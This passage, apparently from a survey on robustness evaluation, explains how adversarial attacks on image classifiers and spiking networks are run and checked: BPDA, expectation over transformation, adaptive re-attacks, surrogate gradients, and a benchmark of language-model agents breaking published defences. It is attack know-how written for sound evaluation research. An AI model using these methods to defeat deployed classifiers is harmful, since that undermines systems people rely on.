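On the distilled network, AutoAttack's PGD had an attack error of 1% with the cross-entropy loss and 100% with its other loss. The second loss divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so the scale of the logits doesn't affect it. However, this divisor became tiny on a colour-image defence that gives nearly equal scores to all classes for unusual images, and the attack error was only 80%, against 98% with cross-entropy.

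Gradients can also disappear because part of a defence has no useful derivative. Hummel and colleagues tried rounding each pixel to one of 16 grey levels before classification. On the images from their PGD attack at ε = 0.15, this cut attack error from 67.5% to 53.4%. But they had made those images against the network without the rounding, so the test shows only how the defence does against an attacker who doesn't know about it. (They offered it as an illustration and not as evidence of strong protection.)

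An attacker who knows about the rounding still can't use its gradient directly, because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. The standard solution is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the rounding when computing the network's output but treats it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This works because a rounded pixel is close to the original. Surrogate gradients for spiking networks use the same idea.

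Randomness causes a different problem. If a defence makes random changes to each image, the gradient from one run may be no guide to the next. The attacker can average it over n runs,

∇L ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇L(f_rᵢ(x), y),

where rᵢ is the i-th random draw and f_rᵢ is the network with that draw. This technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), costs n times as much computation per step.

### What happened when researchers attacked published defences again

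In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-attacked defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and showed that masked gradients had given a false sense of security. According to Carlini and colleagues, the three spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as testing them.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and attacked each with a method designed for it. All thirteen were weaker than their inventors had reported. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were usually simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers.

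One of the thirteen was an MNIST defence against attacks that change a limited number of pixels. It kept only the strongest components of each image's cosine transform, rebuilt the image from them and classified the result. Its inventors claimed over 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels. That claim was implausible because earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels was enough to make people read a different digit.

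The original test was flawed because the inventors generated adversarial images against the undefended network and then checked whether the compression repaired them. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the compression and the network together, which took little work because the compression was already fully differentiable. The median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. The attack therefore succeeded on more than half the images at about a quarter of the perturbation budget at which the defence was supposed to protect 75% of them.

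Another of the thirteen, a generative classifier, was harder to analyse. For each possible digit, it drew ten random codes, rebuilt the image from each, and combined four terms into a score. Standard attacks had failed on it, even with a budget of 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues first tried random changes at ε = 0.3, and accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand attempts. This happened because the scores varied so much that the classifier misread even an unmodified digit 5–10% of the time. If the chance of error is 5% per attempt, submitting the same image 50 times gives a 92% chance of at least one misclassification.

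A fair attack on such a network has to find images that fool it reliably. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four terms differed much between classes. They ran PGD on that term alone, using 100 random codes instead of ten to make the gradient more stable, and reduced accuracy to below 5%. On rate-encoded spiking networks too, an attack with many restarts can make images look adversarial when the network misclassified them only by chance.

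Adversarial training has held up better. Madry and colleagues formulated it in 2017 as a contest between the network and an attacker:

minimise over the weights: the average of [ max L(x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ].

Adversarial training with PGD finds an approximate worst-case version of each training image and trains the network on that version instead of the clean image. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) judged that among defences without a proof of robustness, only adversarial training and its variants had held up over time. The benefit of adversarial training depends on the attack used in training. Tramèr and colleagues found several papers in which adding another defence to adversarial training left the network less robust than adversarial training alone did, probably because the training attack was too weak.

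These re-evaluations used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other datasets, but they give no corrected figure for Fashion-MNIST. The attacks work on Fashion-MNIST without modification, although Liang and colleagues' results suggest that a suitable budget would be smaller. Claimed results on Fashion-MNIST need the same scrutiny as those on MNIST, and there is little reason to trust a defence on Fashion-MNIST if it fails on MNIST.

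### Checks on an attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks to detect attacks that have failed without the researcher noticing. Most compare two attacks when it is clear in advance which should do better.

PGD should cause at least as many misclassifications as FGSM, because it can make the same change to an image and then improve on it. If FGSM causes more, PGD may have a bug or a bad step size, or the gradients may be misleading. Comparing the two attacks also helps because FGSM alone can overstate robustness. A network trained on single-step attacks can learn to distort the gradient near each image, so that FGSM almost always fails while more extensive searches still succeed.

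Attack error should rise with ε, because any change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. With no limit it should reach 100%, since the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. One of the thirteen defences, which combined several networks using error-correcting codes, kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. Its inventors argued that the steep fall in accuracy was evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues took the remaining 40% as a sign of gradient masking, because an effective attack should have left far less. They found an unstable chain of logarithms in the code, removed it and improved the attack. This raised attack error on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 from 43% to over 95%.

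A white-box attack should do better than a black-box attack because it can use the network's inner workings as well as everything available to a black-box attack. Black-box attacks include the Square Attack, attacks that see only the predicted class, and transfer attacks, which design images against a similar network and try them on the defended one. If any of these breaks images that PGD can't, the defence is probably masking its gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the results image by image, because similar totals can hide such cases. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. These checks can miss gradient masking in a randomised defence, since most gradient-free attacks also do badly against randomness. In that case, the researcher should fix the random draw and make sure the attack succeeds before switching the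 randomness back on.

An attack should use enough steps that doubling the number doesn't change the result. The threat model limits the change to the image, not the attacker's computing time, and hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The number of steps needed depends on the network and the perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues say that 100 to 1,000 steps are usually enough for a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they mention a case that needed a million.

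A defence that trains several networks to disagree with each other shows how much this can matter. Its inventors used ten steps on CIFAR-10 and reported an attack error of about 52% at ε = 0.01. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, the error rose to 74%. It reached 80% with 50 steps and 90% with 250. Further steps made no difference, so the attack now passed the doubling check, even though it still failed on a tenth of the images. Three restarts raised the error to 93%, and a different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, eventually succeeded on every image.

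Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to use their list of checks as a certificate, because the checks are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good test. A useless defence could pass all of them, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, does not satisfy every item. Each check can still rule out one kind of mistake, and failing it is a reason to investigate.

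The table from Hummel and colleagues passes two of the checks. PGD causes more errors than FGSM at every budget above zero, and the error rates under both attacks rise to nearly 100%. This confirms that the attack code works in the ordinary case of a network with no defence, but a researcher with a new defence would have to repeat the checks on the defended network.

### Planting an adversarial image

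All these checks look for signs of trouble in an attack's results. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a more direct test, the binarization test, in which the researcher plants adversarial images and sees whether the attack can find them. For each test image it works as follows:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the image, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge.
2. Pass all the copies through the defended network, but stop before its last layer.
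3. Train a new last layer to answer one question: is this copy from the inside or from the edge? If it can't separate the two groups perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered image.

The modified network classifies the unaltered image as "inside" and the copies at the edge, which are permitted changes, as "edge". At least one adversarial image must therefore exist, and an attack that doesn't find one has failed. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The modified network keeps most of the defended network, so anything that masks gradients in the defended network will probably mask them here too.

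To check that the test is not too easy, Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, a high score means little. The researcher can make the test harder by adding more inside copies or by moving the new decision boundary closer to the edge copies.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences whose evaluations were known to be weak (a different set from the thirteen in the 2020 study, with some overlap). The original attacks failed the test on eleven of them. One defence had a reported attack error of 39.85%, but its attack found the planted images only 4% of the time. The code had left some layers in training mode, which changed the network during the attack. They fixed this and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to a perfect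 1.0, and attack error on the actual defence rose to at least 99%.

The binarization test missed two cases. In the first, the attack was sound, but the researchers had set it to move away from the network's own answer instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network when the network was wrong to begin with. The test can't detect this because its new last layer always classifies the unaltered image correctly. In the second, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

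A low score means that the attack is too weak to support a claim of robustness, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95, although they had broken the defences they targeted, which suggests that even better attacks exist.

### Warning signs during the attack

Pintor and colleagues look at what happens while the attack is running. They define six indicators, each linked to a known cause and a remedy:

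| Indicator | How to measure it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer returns an error | BPDA, or a numerically stable loss |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient, as in EOT |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial image but returned a different, harmless one | Keep the best image found |
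| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no budget | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found a bug called silent success in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). The code returned the last image on the attack path even if an earlier one had fooled the network. Any attack error measured with the affected versions could therefore be too low.

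The distilled MNIST network triggered the first and last indicators. A second example, an attack on a CIFAR-10 network defended by k-winners-take-all, had several faults. This defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so a small change to the image makes the network's scores jump. Under the original attack, the network's error was 33% on 100 images. Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points, kept the best image found and used more steps, which raised the error to 91%. AutoAttack's two versions of PGD reached only 65% and 72%, because neither averages out the jumps.

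Their most surprising result, which is harder to interpret, came from testing six recent defences that had no known break, five of them from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks. The unconstrained attack failed on some images for every defence, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But for five of the six, it failed on only two to five of the ten images they tried, and they did not demonstrate a higher attack error within the budget. The result is a reason to test these defences further, but it doesn't refute their reported robustness.

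RobustBench has since added a simpler warning, which appears when the Square Attack succeeds on more images than AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this warning can miss flawed tests, because finding adversarial images without gradients is difficult and slow.

### Can a machine do the re-evaluation?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could test every defence thoroughly. For any fixed attack, someone can build a useless defence that stops it. AutoAttack had already been run on four of the thirteen defences they attacked, and on two of these it succeeded only partially, while their hand-made attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious images.

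However, a language model that can read a paper and write code is not limited to a fixed attack, and might be able to do the part that Tramèr and colleagues reserved for people. AutoAdvExBench measures how well such models do this. It gives an agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and revise its work, a paper describing an image defence, together with the defence's code. The agent must produce adversarial images that break the defence. A program can score the attack by checking how many of the images the defended network gets wrong.

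The benchmark's makers started from 612,495 preprints and used automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe defences. They narrowed these by hand to 211 distinct defences with public code. They could run the code for only 46 papers, and the rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The 46 papers gave 51 implementations, since some had several versions. The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and clear.

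In results from March 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. The exercises implement actual defences from the literature, so much of the gap must come from the difficulty of working with messy research code rather than from the ideas behind the attacks.

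Some of the defences already had published attacks, which a model might have seen in training. The benchmark's makers doubted that this helped much, because even giving the agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate. They also caution that a successful attack does not prove that the original defence fails, since their version may be simplified or badly tuned. The success rates date from early 2025, and language models have become much more capable since then. Old code is also hard to get running. Of the 211 defences with public code, about four in five never reached the stage where an agent could attack them.

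## Attack tests on spiking networks

Gradient attacks on spiking networks rely on surrogate gradients, because the true gradient is zero for almost every image. If the surrogate points in a poor direction, the attack fails even when many adversarial images exist within the budget. This is an unintentional form of gradient masking.

Training uses the same surrogates as attacks but is much less sensitive to which one is chosen. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which several surrogates all trained networks reasonably well on MNIST, N-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training combines gradients from thousands of images, so errors can partly cancel out, whereas an attack needs a good gradient for one particular image.

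### Sharp and flat surrogates

A common surrogate is the arctangent,

g(x) = α / (2·[1 + (παx/2)²]),

where x is the membrane potential minus the threshold and α sets the sharpness. It is the slope of the smooth curve ½ + arctan(παx/2)/π, which replaces the step in the gradient calculation. For a neuron with a potential 0.5 above the threshold, two values of α give:

| α | Smooth curve at x = 0.5 (true step: 1) | Slope at the threshold | Slope at x = 0.5 |
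|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 5 | 0.08 |

The sharper curve is closer to the real step, but its slope at x = 0.5 is only 1.6% of its peak, compared with 29% for the flatter one. The few neurons near the threshold then dominate the gradient, so the attack gets almost no information about how to make the others fire or stop firing. The effect compounds with depth. Ignoring the weights, a path through five neurons at x = 0.5 multiplies the gradient by 0.002 with the flatter curve and by 0.000003 with the sharper one.

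A very flat curve keeps every neuron in the calculation, but it describes a network whose neurons fire by degrees, and the direction that fools such a network may not fool the real one. The attacker therefore has to trade accuracy against vanishing. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, measure the vanishing by the area under g between −x and x. For the arctangent this is

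G(x) = (2/π)·arctan(πα|x|/2),

which is 0.64 for the flatter curve in the example and 0.92 for the sharper one. For the true step it is 1 at any distance from the threshold.

### Attempts to find a better gradient

The early work dealt with a different obstacle, which is that a gradient consists of real numbers but a binary input can only change by whole spikes. In 2021, Liang, Hu and others proposed a "spike-compatible" gradient. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding* (Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu, 2025) describes the attack as applying a random mask that keeps each change with a probability equal to the size of the gradient at that element. This produces valid binary inputs, but it doesn't limit the number of changes, and it still needs a surrogate to calculate the gradient.

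Xu and colleagues tested how much the choice of surrogate matters. They ran Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack, with seven surrogates against the same networks. They used 1,000 correctly classified images for each CIFAR dataset (CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes) and 2,000 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. At ε = 0.031 some of the attack success rates were:

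| Network | Best surrogate | Worst surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended VGG-16 | Arctangent, 94.6% | Fast sigmoid, 17.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended spiking ResNet-18 | Piecewise exponential, 100% | Rectangle, 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with generated images | Rectangle, 56.0% | Fast sigmoid, 34.1% |
| CIFAR-100, HIRE | Piecewise linear, 95.9% | Piecewise exponential, 26.2% |

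The first network would have appeared to withstand more than 80% of attacks if it had been attacked with the fast sigmoid alone. (The paper's running text gives the arctangent's success rate as 64.6%, apparently a misprint.) No surrogate was best on every network. The piecewise exponential was best on this ImageNet network but among the worst on several CIFAR networks.

HIRE is a defence that adds adversarial noise during the training of a spiking network. In attacks on networks trained this way, the training surrogate worked best on CIFAR-10, with a success rate of 98.5%. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 68.0%, while the piecewise linear surrogate reached 95.9%. An attacker who reuses the training surrogate can therefore miss a large share of the adversarial images.

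In 2023 Bu, Ding and colleagues, in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, tried to avoid the individual spikes altogether. They first shuffled the order of each neuron's output spikes, which destroys any information in the timing but keeps the number of spikes. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of one network fell only from 93.06% to 92.21%. Since the spike counts evidently carried most of the information, they calculated gradients through each neuron's average firing rate:

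∂L/∂r_j = Σᵢ (∂L/∂rᵢ)·(∂rᵢ/∂Iᵢ)·(∂Iᵢ/∂r_j),

where r is a firing rate, I is the average input current, and the sum runs over the neurons i that receive spikes from neuron j. The middle factor says how much faster a neuron fires when its input grows. The true relationship is a staircase, so Bu and colleagues replaced it with two straight lines. With a decay factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 1, their settings give a slope of 0.2 for currents up to 0.1, about 0.52 from there to 2, and zero beyond.

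This rate gradient approximation (RGA) raised the success rate of FGSM at 8/255 on one CIFAR-10 network from 86.3% to 93.7%. With five steps of PGD, attacks with either gradient succeeded on more than 99% of images, so undefended networks are too easy a target to show which gradient is better under a stronger attack. HART, a later method by Hao, Bu and others, added information about spike timing to the firing rates.

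An attack can also combine several surrogates. Xu and colleagues' Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation attack does this and mixes gradients from several networks. They report that it is three times as effective as Auto-PGD against groups of adversarially trained spiking networks. However, it tries to fool several networks with the same image, so this result doesn't measure how much combining surrogates would help against a single network. A simpler option in that case is to run an attack once with each surrogate and count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

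Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, instead fitted the surrogate to the network under attack. Their potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG) is a bell curve:

g(u) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−(u − θ − b)² / (2σ²)),

where u is the membrane potential, θ the threshold, σ the standard deviation of the potentials observed while the network runs, and b = 0.5σ. If potentials vary widely, more neurons could plausibly cross the threshold, and the curve becomes wider to include them. The shift b corrects an imbalance. Most potentials lie below the threshold, so without it the attack would concentrate on making silent neurons fire and neglect the ones it could silence.

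On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, FGSM at 8/255 succeeded on 52.4% of images with the training surrogate, 68.6% with an arctangent and 79.6% with PDSG. Lun and colleagues also ran tests on 100 N-MNIST recordings, which are the most direct evidence here about any of the three small datasets. The figures are success rates under a limit on the number of changed elements, out of 23,120:

| Attack method and limit | Training surrogate | RGA | HART | PDSG |
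|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike-compatible gradient, under 800 | 18% | 15% | 0% | 34% |
| SpikeFool, under 800 | 93% | 20% | 46% | 27% |
| Sparse dynamic attack, under 200 | 23% | 9% | 22% | 63% |
| Sparse dynamic attack, under 800 | 93% | 86% | 92% | 99% |

The choice of surrogate gradient also matters on N-MNIST, but the best one depends on the attack, and PDSG did badly with SpikeFool. With the strongest attack and the larger perturbation limit, all four surrogates gave high success rates, so a poor gradient matters most when the attacker can change very little.

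### Adapting the slope during the attack

PDSG calculates its spread from a batch of images. Wang and colleagues' adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG) instead gives every neuron its own sharpness at each time step, separately for each image, and updates it as the attack proceeds.

The attacker chooses a limit A on the average vanishing G. Because G rises ever more slowly with distance from the threshold, its average can't exceed its value at the average distance. The limit therefore holds if

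α = ω / E|u|,

where u now means the potential minus the threshold and ω is a constant fixed by A. For the arctangent, ω = (2/π)·tan(πA/2). With A = 0.87, ω is about 3.07. A neuron that is typically 0.1 from its threshold then gets a sharp curve with α = 31, while one that is typically 2 away gets a flat one with α = 1.5. Each neuron has the sharpest curve that keeps its expected vanishing within the limit.

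The average distance isn't known in advance and changes with the image, so ASSG keeps two running averages:

M_k = β₁M_{k−1} + (1 − β₁)·|u_k|

D_k = β₂D_{k−1} + (1 − β₂)·(distance of the current value from M_k)

α_k = ω / (M_k + γD_k).

M estimates the average distance from the threshold. D estimates how much that distance fluctuates, and slightly flattens the curve for neurons where it fluctuates a lot. The usual settings are β₁ = β₂ = 0.9 and γ = 1.5.

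Better gradients alone were not enough. Wang and colleagues found that PGD and Auto-PGD still hadn't converged after hundreds of steps, so they also changed the search. Their method, stable adaptive PGD (SA-PGD), uses the gradient g of the loss in these updates:

m_k = β_m·m_{k−1} + g/‖g‖₁

v_k = β_v·v_{k−1} + g²/‖g²‖₁

t_k = clip(η·m_k / (√v_k + ξ), −η, η)

x_{k+1} = Proj(x_k + t_k).

All operations apply to each pixel separately, except the norms ‖·‖₁, which sum absolute values over the image. The sum m accumulates recent gradients with their signs, v accumulates their squares, η is the largest permitted step, and ξ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Ordinary PGD moves a pixel by a full step even if its gradient keeps changing sign. In SA-PGD, opposite gradients partly cancel in m but not in v. With the paper's settings (β_m = 0.5, β_v = 0.8), a pixel whose gradient alternates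 in sign eventually moves, before clipping, a third as far per step as one with a steady gradient of the same size.

They tested the combination on spiking networks defended by adversarial training or by TRADES, a variant that trades clean accuracy against robustness. The third dataset, CIFAR10-DVS, consists of event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 images. These are attack success rates after 100 steps at ε = 8/255, all with Auto-PGD except in the last column:

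| Dataset and defence | RGA | PDSG | HART | Training surrogate | ASSG | ASSG with SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 63.9% | 69.3% | 77.2% | 75.4% | 84.1% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 57.0% | 59.2% | 70.6% | 66.3% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 82.5% | 84.2% | 89.9% | 88.2% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, adversarial training | 32.1% | 33.4% | 35.4% | 36.1% | 47.0% | 49.1% |
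| CIFAR10-DVS, TRADES | 30.7% | 32.7% | 34.0% | 34.2% | 36.2% | 36.8% |

The first network classified 78.7% of unmodified images correctly. If the success rate counts only those images, as is usual, accuracy under attack was 19% with the training surrogate and 9% with the new method, so about half of the apparent robustness was due to the weaker attack.

RGA and PDSG did worse here than the training surrogate they were meant to improve on. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the earlier comparisons, which used at most ten PGD steps and so could favor a gradient that raises the loss quickly at first and then stalls. That is plausible, but the networks also differed. Lun and colleagues' defended network was trained against a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the budget used here, and on it PDSG beat the training surrogate by 62% to 28%, so an evaluator can't assume that a ranking of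 surrogates will carry over to a new network.

Trying several fixed values of α would capture much of ASSG's advantage without a new algorithm. When SA-PGD was run on the first network in the table, it succeeded on 75.1% of images with the training surrogate, 84.0% with the best arctangent surrogate using a single fixed α, and 88.4% with ASSG, so tuning α would provide about two-thirds of the gain.

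The difference was far larger for parallel spiking neurons, which do not reset after a spike. On CIFAR-10, SA-PGD succeeded on 43% of images with HART, 79% with the training surrogate and 99% with ASSG. HART's formulas assume a particular kind of neuron, and a researcher who relied on it would have greatly overestimated this network's robustness.

Even these figures are lower bounds. The supplement to *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* shows that the loss under ASSG starts to level off only at around 1,000 steps. Raising γ from 1.5 to 3.5 increased the attack's success rate on the first network from 88.4% to 89.3%. ASSG is modestly slower than the training surrogate, taking 15.4 seconds rather than 11.3 for 100 steps on 256 images.

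Wang and colleagues did not test MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or N-MNIST, so applying their results to those datasets is an inference. The neurons have the same step, so the underlying problem is the same, but the size of the effect could be quite different. Their main image network has 19 layers, while many MNIST networks have only a few, so errors in the surrogate have less chance to build up. SA-PGD also makes graded changes under an ℓ∞ budget, which doesn't work for binary N-MNIST. Only a rerun on Liang and colleagues' networks would show whether an adaptive slope raises the attack errors in their tables.

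### Random spikes

Rate encoding can also make a spiking network look more robust than it is, because each random draw of spikes gives the attacker a different gradient.

Mukhoty and colleagues calculate how much two encodings of the same image x differ at a single time step. The expected number of differing positions is

2·Σᵢ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ).

For CIFAR-10, this averages 994 of 3,072 positions. An attack that shifts every value by 8/255 would change about 96 positions on average if the random draws stayed the same. The noise is therefore about ten times as large as the attacker's signal.

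The attacker can recover the signal with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over several encodings at each step. The encoder has no useful derivative, but the expected value of a spike equals the pixel's brightness, so the attacker can treat the encoder's derivative as 1. Wang and colleagues averaged over ten encodings per step. On a rate-encoded CIFAR-10 network, HART then succeeded slightly more often than ASSG (63.6% against 62.8%), so their adaptive surrogate is not the strongest choice for every spiking network.

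Without enough averaging, an iterative attack can do worse than its single-step version, which is a standard warning sign. In Bu and colleagues' tests on a rate-encoded network with 16 time steps, FGSM with the ordinary surrogate succeeded on 55.0% of images but five-step PGD on only 51.9%. On a similar network that received the pixel values directly, PGD succeeded on 99.4%. When they ran the rate-encoded network for twice as many time steps during the attack, which also averages out some of the noise, the success rate of FGSM with RGA rose from 58.0% to 60.5%.

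The number of time steps affects the network as well as the attack. Over T steps, the average of the spikes from a pixel of intensity x has a standard deviation of √(x(1−x)/T). For a mid-grey pixel this is 0.25 at T = 4 and 0.05 at T = 100. More steps give the network a less noisy version of both the image and any perturbation. Mukhoty and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 78.8%, 82.2%, 83.4% and 84.2% at 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps on CIFAR-10, and they note that robustness falls as T grows. Two papers that use different numbers of steps may therefore report different robustness for otherwise identical networks.

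On MNIST the encoder should add less noise, because a pure black or white pixel always produces the same spikes and only the spikes from the grey edges of the strokes vary. Fashion-MNIST has more grey pixels, so its encoding is more random. Part of any difference in robustness between the two datasets could therefore come from the encoder.

Mukhoty and colleagues wanted to reduce the noise. Their signed rate encoding subtracts the average image from the input and represents negative values with negative spikes. A pixel of 0.5 with an average of 0.4 becomes 0.1, and its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. They also devised a sparse encoding attack, which changes up to k spikes per time step after the encoding, and used it for adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 accuracies with four time steps were:

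| Encoding and training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | Sparse attack, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate, ordinary | 78.8% | 38.9% | 44.3% |
| Signed, ordinary | 82.1% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| Rate, trained on the sparse attack | 75.3% | 37.2% | 55.3% |
| Signed, trained on the sparse attack | 79.1% | 51.9% | 80.2% |

With ordinary training, signed encoding gained 3.3 points of clean accuracy and lost 2.0 points under PGD, as one would expect from less noise. The final figure in the last row is much higher, but it can't be a valid measure of robustness because accuracy under attack exceeded clean accuracy, even though the attacker could have left the spikes unchanged. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the same kind of network went from 84.0% without an attack to 92.3% with one, so the attack was correcting the network's mistakes. The network may have learned to use the attack's changes, which depend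 on the correct label, as clues.

The PGD results are more credible, but the advantage under PGD shrinks with averaging. When Mukhoty and colleagues averaged over ten encodings in both the classifier and the attack, accuracy under PGD fell from 51.9% to 45.2%. A signed network trained on plain FGSM examples also scored 45.2%, so training on the sparse attack no longer had any benefit over training on FGSM. Signed encoding could also add noise on MNIST, because subtracting the average would turn many black and white pixels into intermediate values.

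### Are spiking networks inherently more robust?

Many researchers have thought that spiking networks are inherently robust to input perturbations, and Bu and colleagues summarise the reasons. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a small change in a neuron's input often has no effect on its output. In leaky neurons, the effect of past input decays, which could stop small disturbances from accumulating. Random encoding adds noise that can hide a perturbation. In 2020 Sharmin and others found that small networks of leaky neurons were more robust than networks of neurons without a leak, and in 2021 El-Allami and others improved robustness by tuning such structural settings alone.

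Theory supports the benefit of random noise, since a classifier that averages over enough noise can be provably robust. Any advantage from the spikes themselves is more doubtful. Bu and colleagues compared six spiking networks, with decay factors from 0.5 to 1, to a conventional network of the same architecture with activations rounded to a limited set of values. Under FGSM with the ordinary surrogate, attack success rates on the spiking networks fluctuated around the rate on the conventional one. With RGA, a better gradient, attacks succeeded more often on all six than on the conventional network, so the apparent advantage of some spiking networks disappeared. The leak made no consistent difference. The comparison used a single-step attack on one dataset, so it doesn't establish that spiking networks are less robust.

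Luu and Luu (2026) defend the claim for certain architectures in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, a revised version of work from 2025. They tested undefended SEW-ResNets, which are deep spiking networks with shortcut connections between layers. On CIFAR-10, one kept 40.6% accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 22.7% for a published network trained for robustness, but its clean accuracy was much lower, at 73.3% against 92.7%.

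They attribute this to sparse gradients. If the gradient is zero for many pixels, the attacker has fewer useful pixels to change. Max pooling is one source of zeros because it passes on only the largest value in each small patch, so the other values receive no gradient. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling in the 18-layer network, accuracy under PGD fell from 34.3% to 25.7% and clean accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.8%.

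Gradient masking would also produce this result. Average pooling gives the attack a denser gradient, so the attack would find more adversarial images even if the number of such images hadn't changed. Luu and Luu checked that the gradients had a stable size, but a gradient of normal size can still point in a poor direction, and they acknowledge that obscured gradients may have influenced their results. A more basic objection is that the true gradient of a spiking network is zero almost everywhere and yet attacks succeed, so zeros in a surrogate gradient can't by themselves show that a network is safe.

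Other results suggest that the attack was too weak. Xu and colleagues attacked an undefended 18-layer SEW-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with nearly the same budget, also using an arctangent surrogate, and Auto-PGD succeeded on 92.3% of images. Luu and Luu's accuracies imply a success rate of about 53% for their version. The two networks differed in training and input encoding, so the attack need not explain the whole gap. A direct test would keep max pooling in the network but use average pooling to calculate the gradient, as BPDA does. If accuracy under attack then fell to the level of the average-pooling network, max pooling had only made adversarial images harder for the attack to find.

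The effect also does not extend to spiking networks in general. In the same study, an undefended 34-layer Spiking-ResNet, a related design with different shortcuts, had only 1.6% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100, compared with 13.3% for the SEW-ResNet of the same depth.

A fair comparison between spiking and conventional networks has to use the same test images, architecture and training method, including any adversarial training. The perturbation budget must apply to the image before it is encoded as spikes, because a limit on pixels and a limit on spikes allow different changes. The two networks should also have similar accuracy on clean images, or the researcher should report results for both at several levels of clean accuracy. Otherwise a poorly trained network may seem robust only because it responds weakly to all inputs.

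Attacks on spiking and conventional networks should be equally thorough, which using the same code doesn't guarantee. Twenty steps of PGD may be plenty for a conventional network with an accurate gradient but far too few for a spiking one. For each network, the number of steps should be increased until the error stops rising. The spiking network should also be tested with several surrogate gradients and at least one attack that uses no gradients.

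If the spiking network uses random encoding, the conventional network should receive the same randomly encoded images, averaged over the same number of time steps. Any advantage the spiking network loses in this comparison came from the encoding noise, and any it keeps could come from the spiking neurons.

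## Attack tests on event recordings

An attacker has more options with an event recording than with an image. The attacker can add events, delete them or move them to another time. If the attacker can only change the recording after software has sorted the events into time bins, the basic change is a flip, which fills an empty cell of the resulting grid or empties a full one.

The natural budget for an attack depends on the kind of change it makes. For added or deleted events, the budget is their number or their share of the events in the recording. For flips, it is the number of changed cells (the ℓ0 distance). For moved events, it can limit how many move, how far each one moves, or the total distance they move.

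The number of changed events can differ from the number of changed cells. In a binary grid, adding an event to a cell that already contains one changes nothing, while emptying a cell requires deleting every event in it. Moving an event can flip two cells, the one it leaves and the one it enters, or none if it stays in the same time bin.

### Adding events and filtering them out

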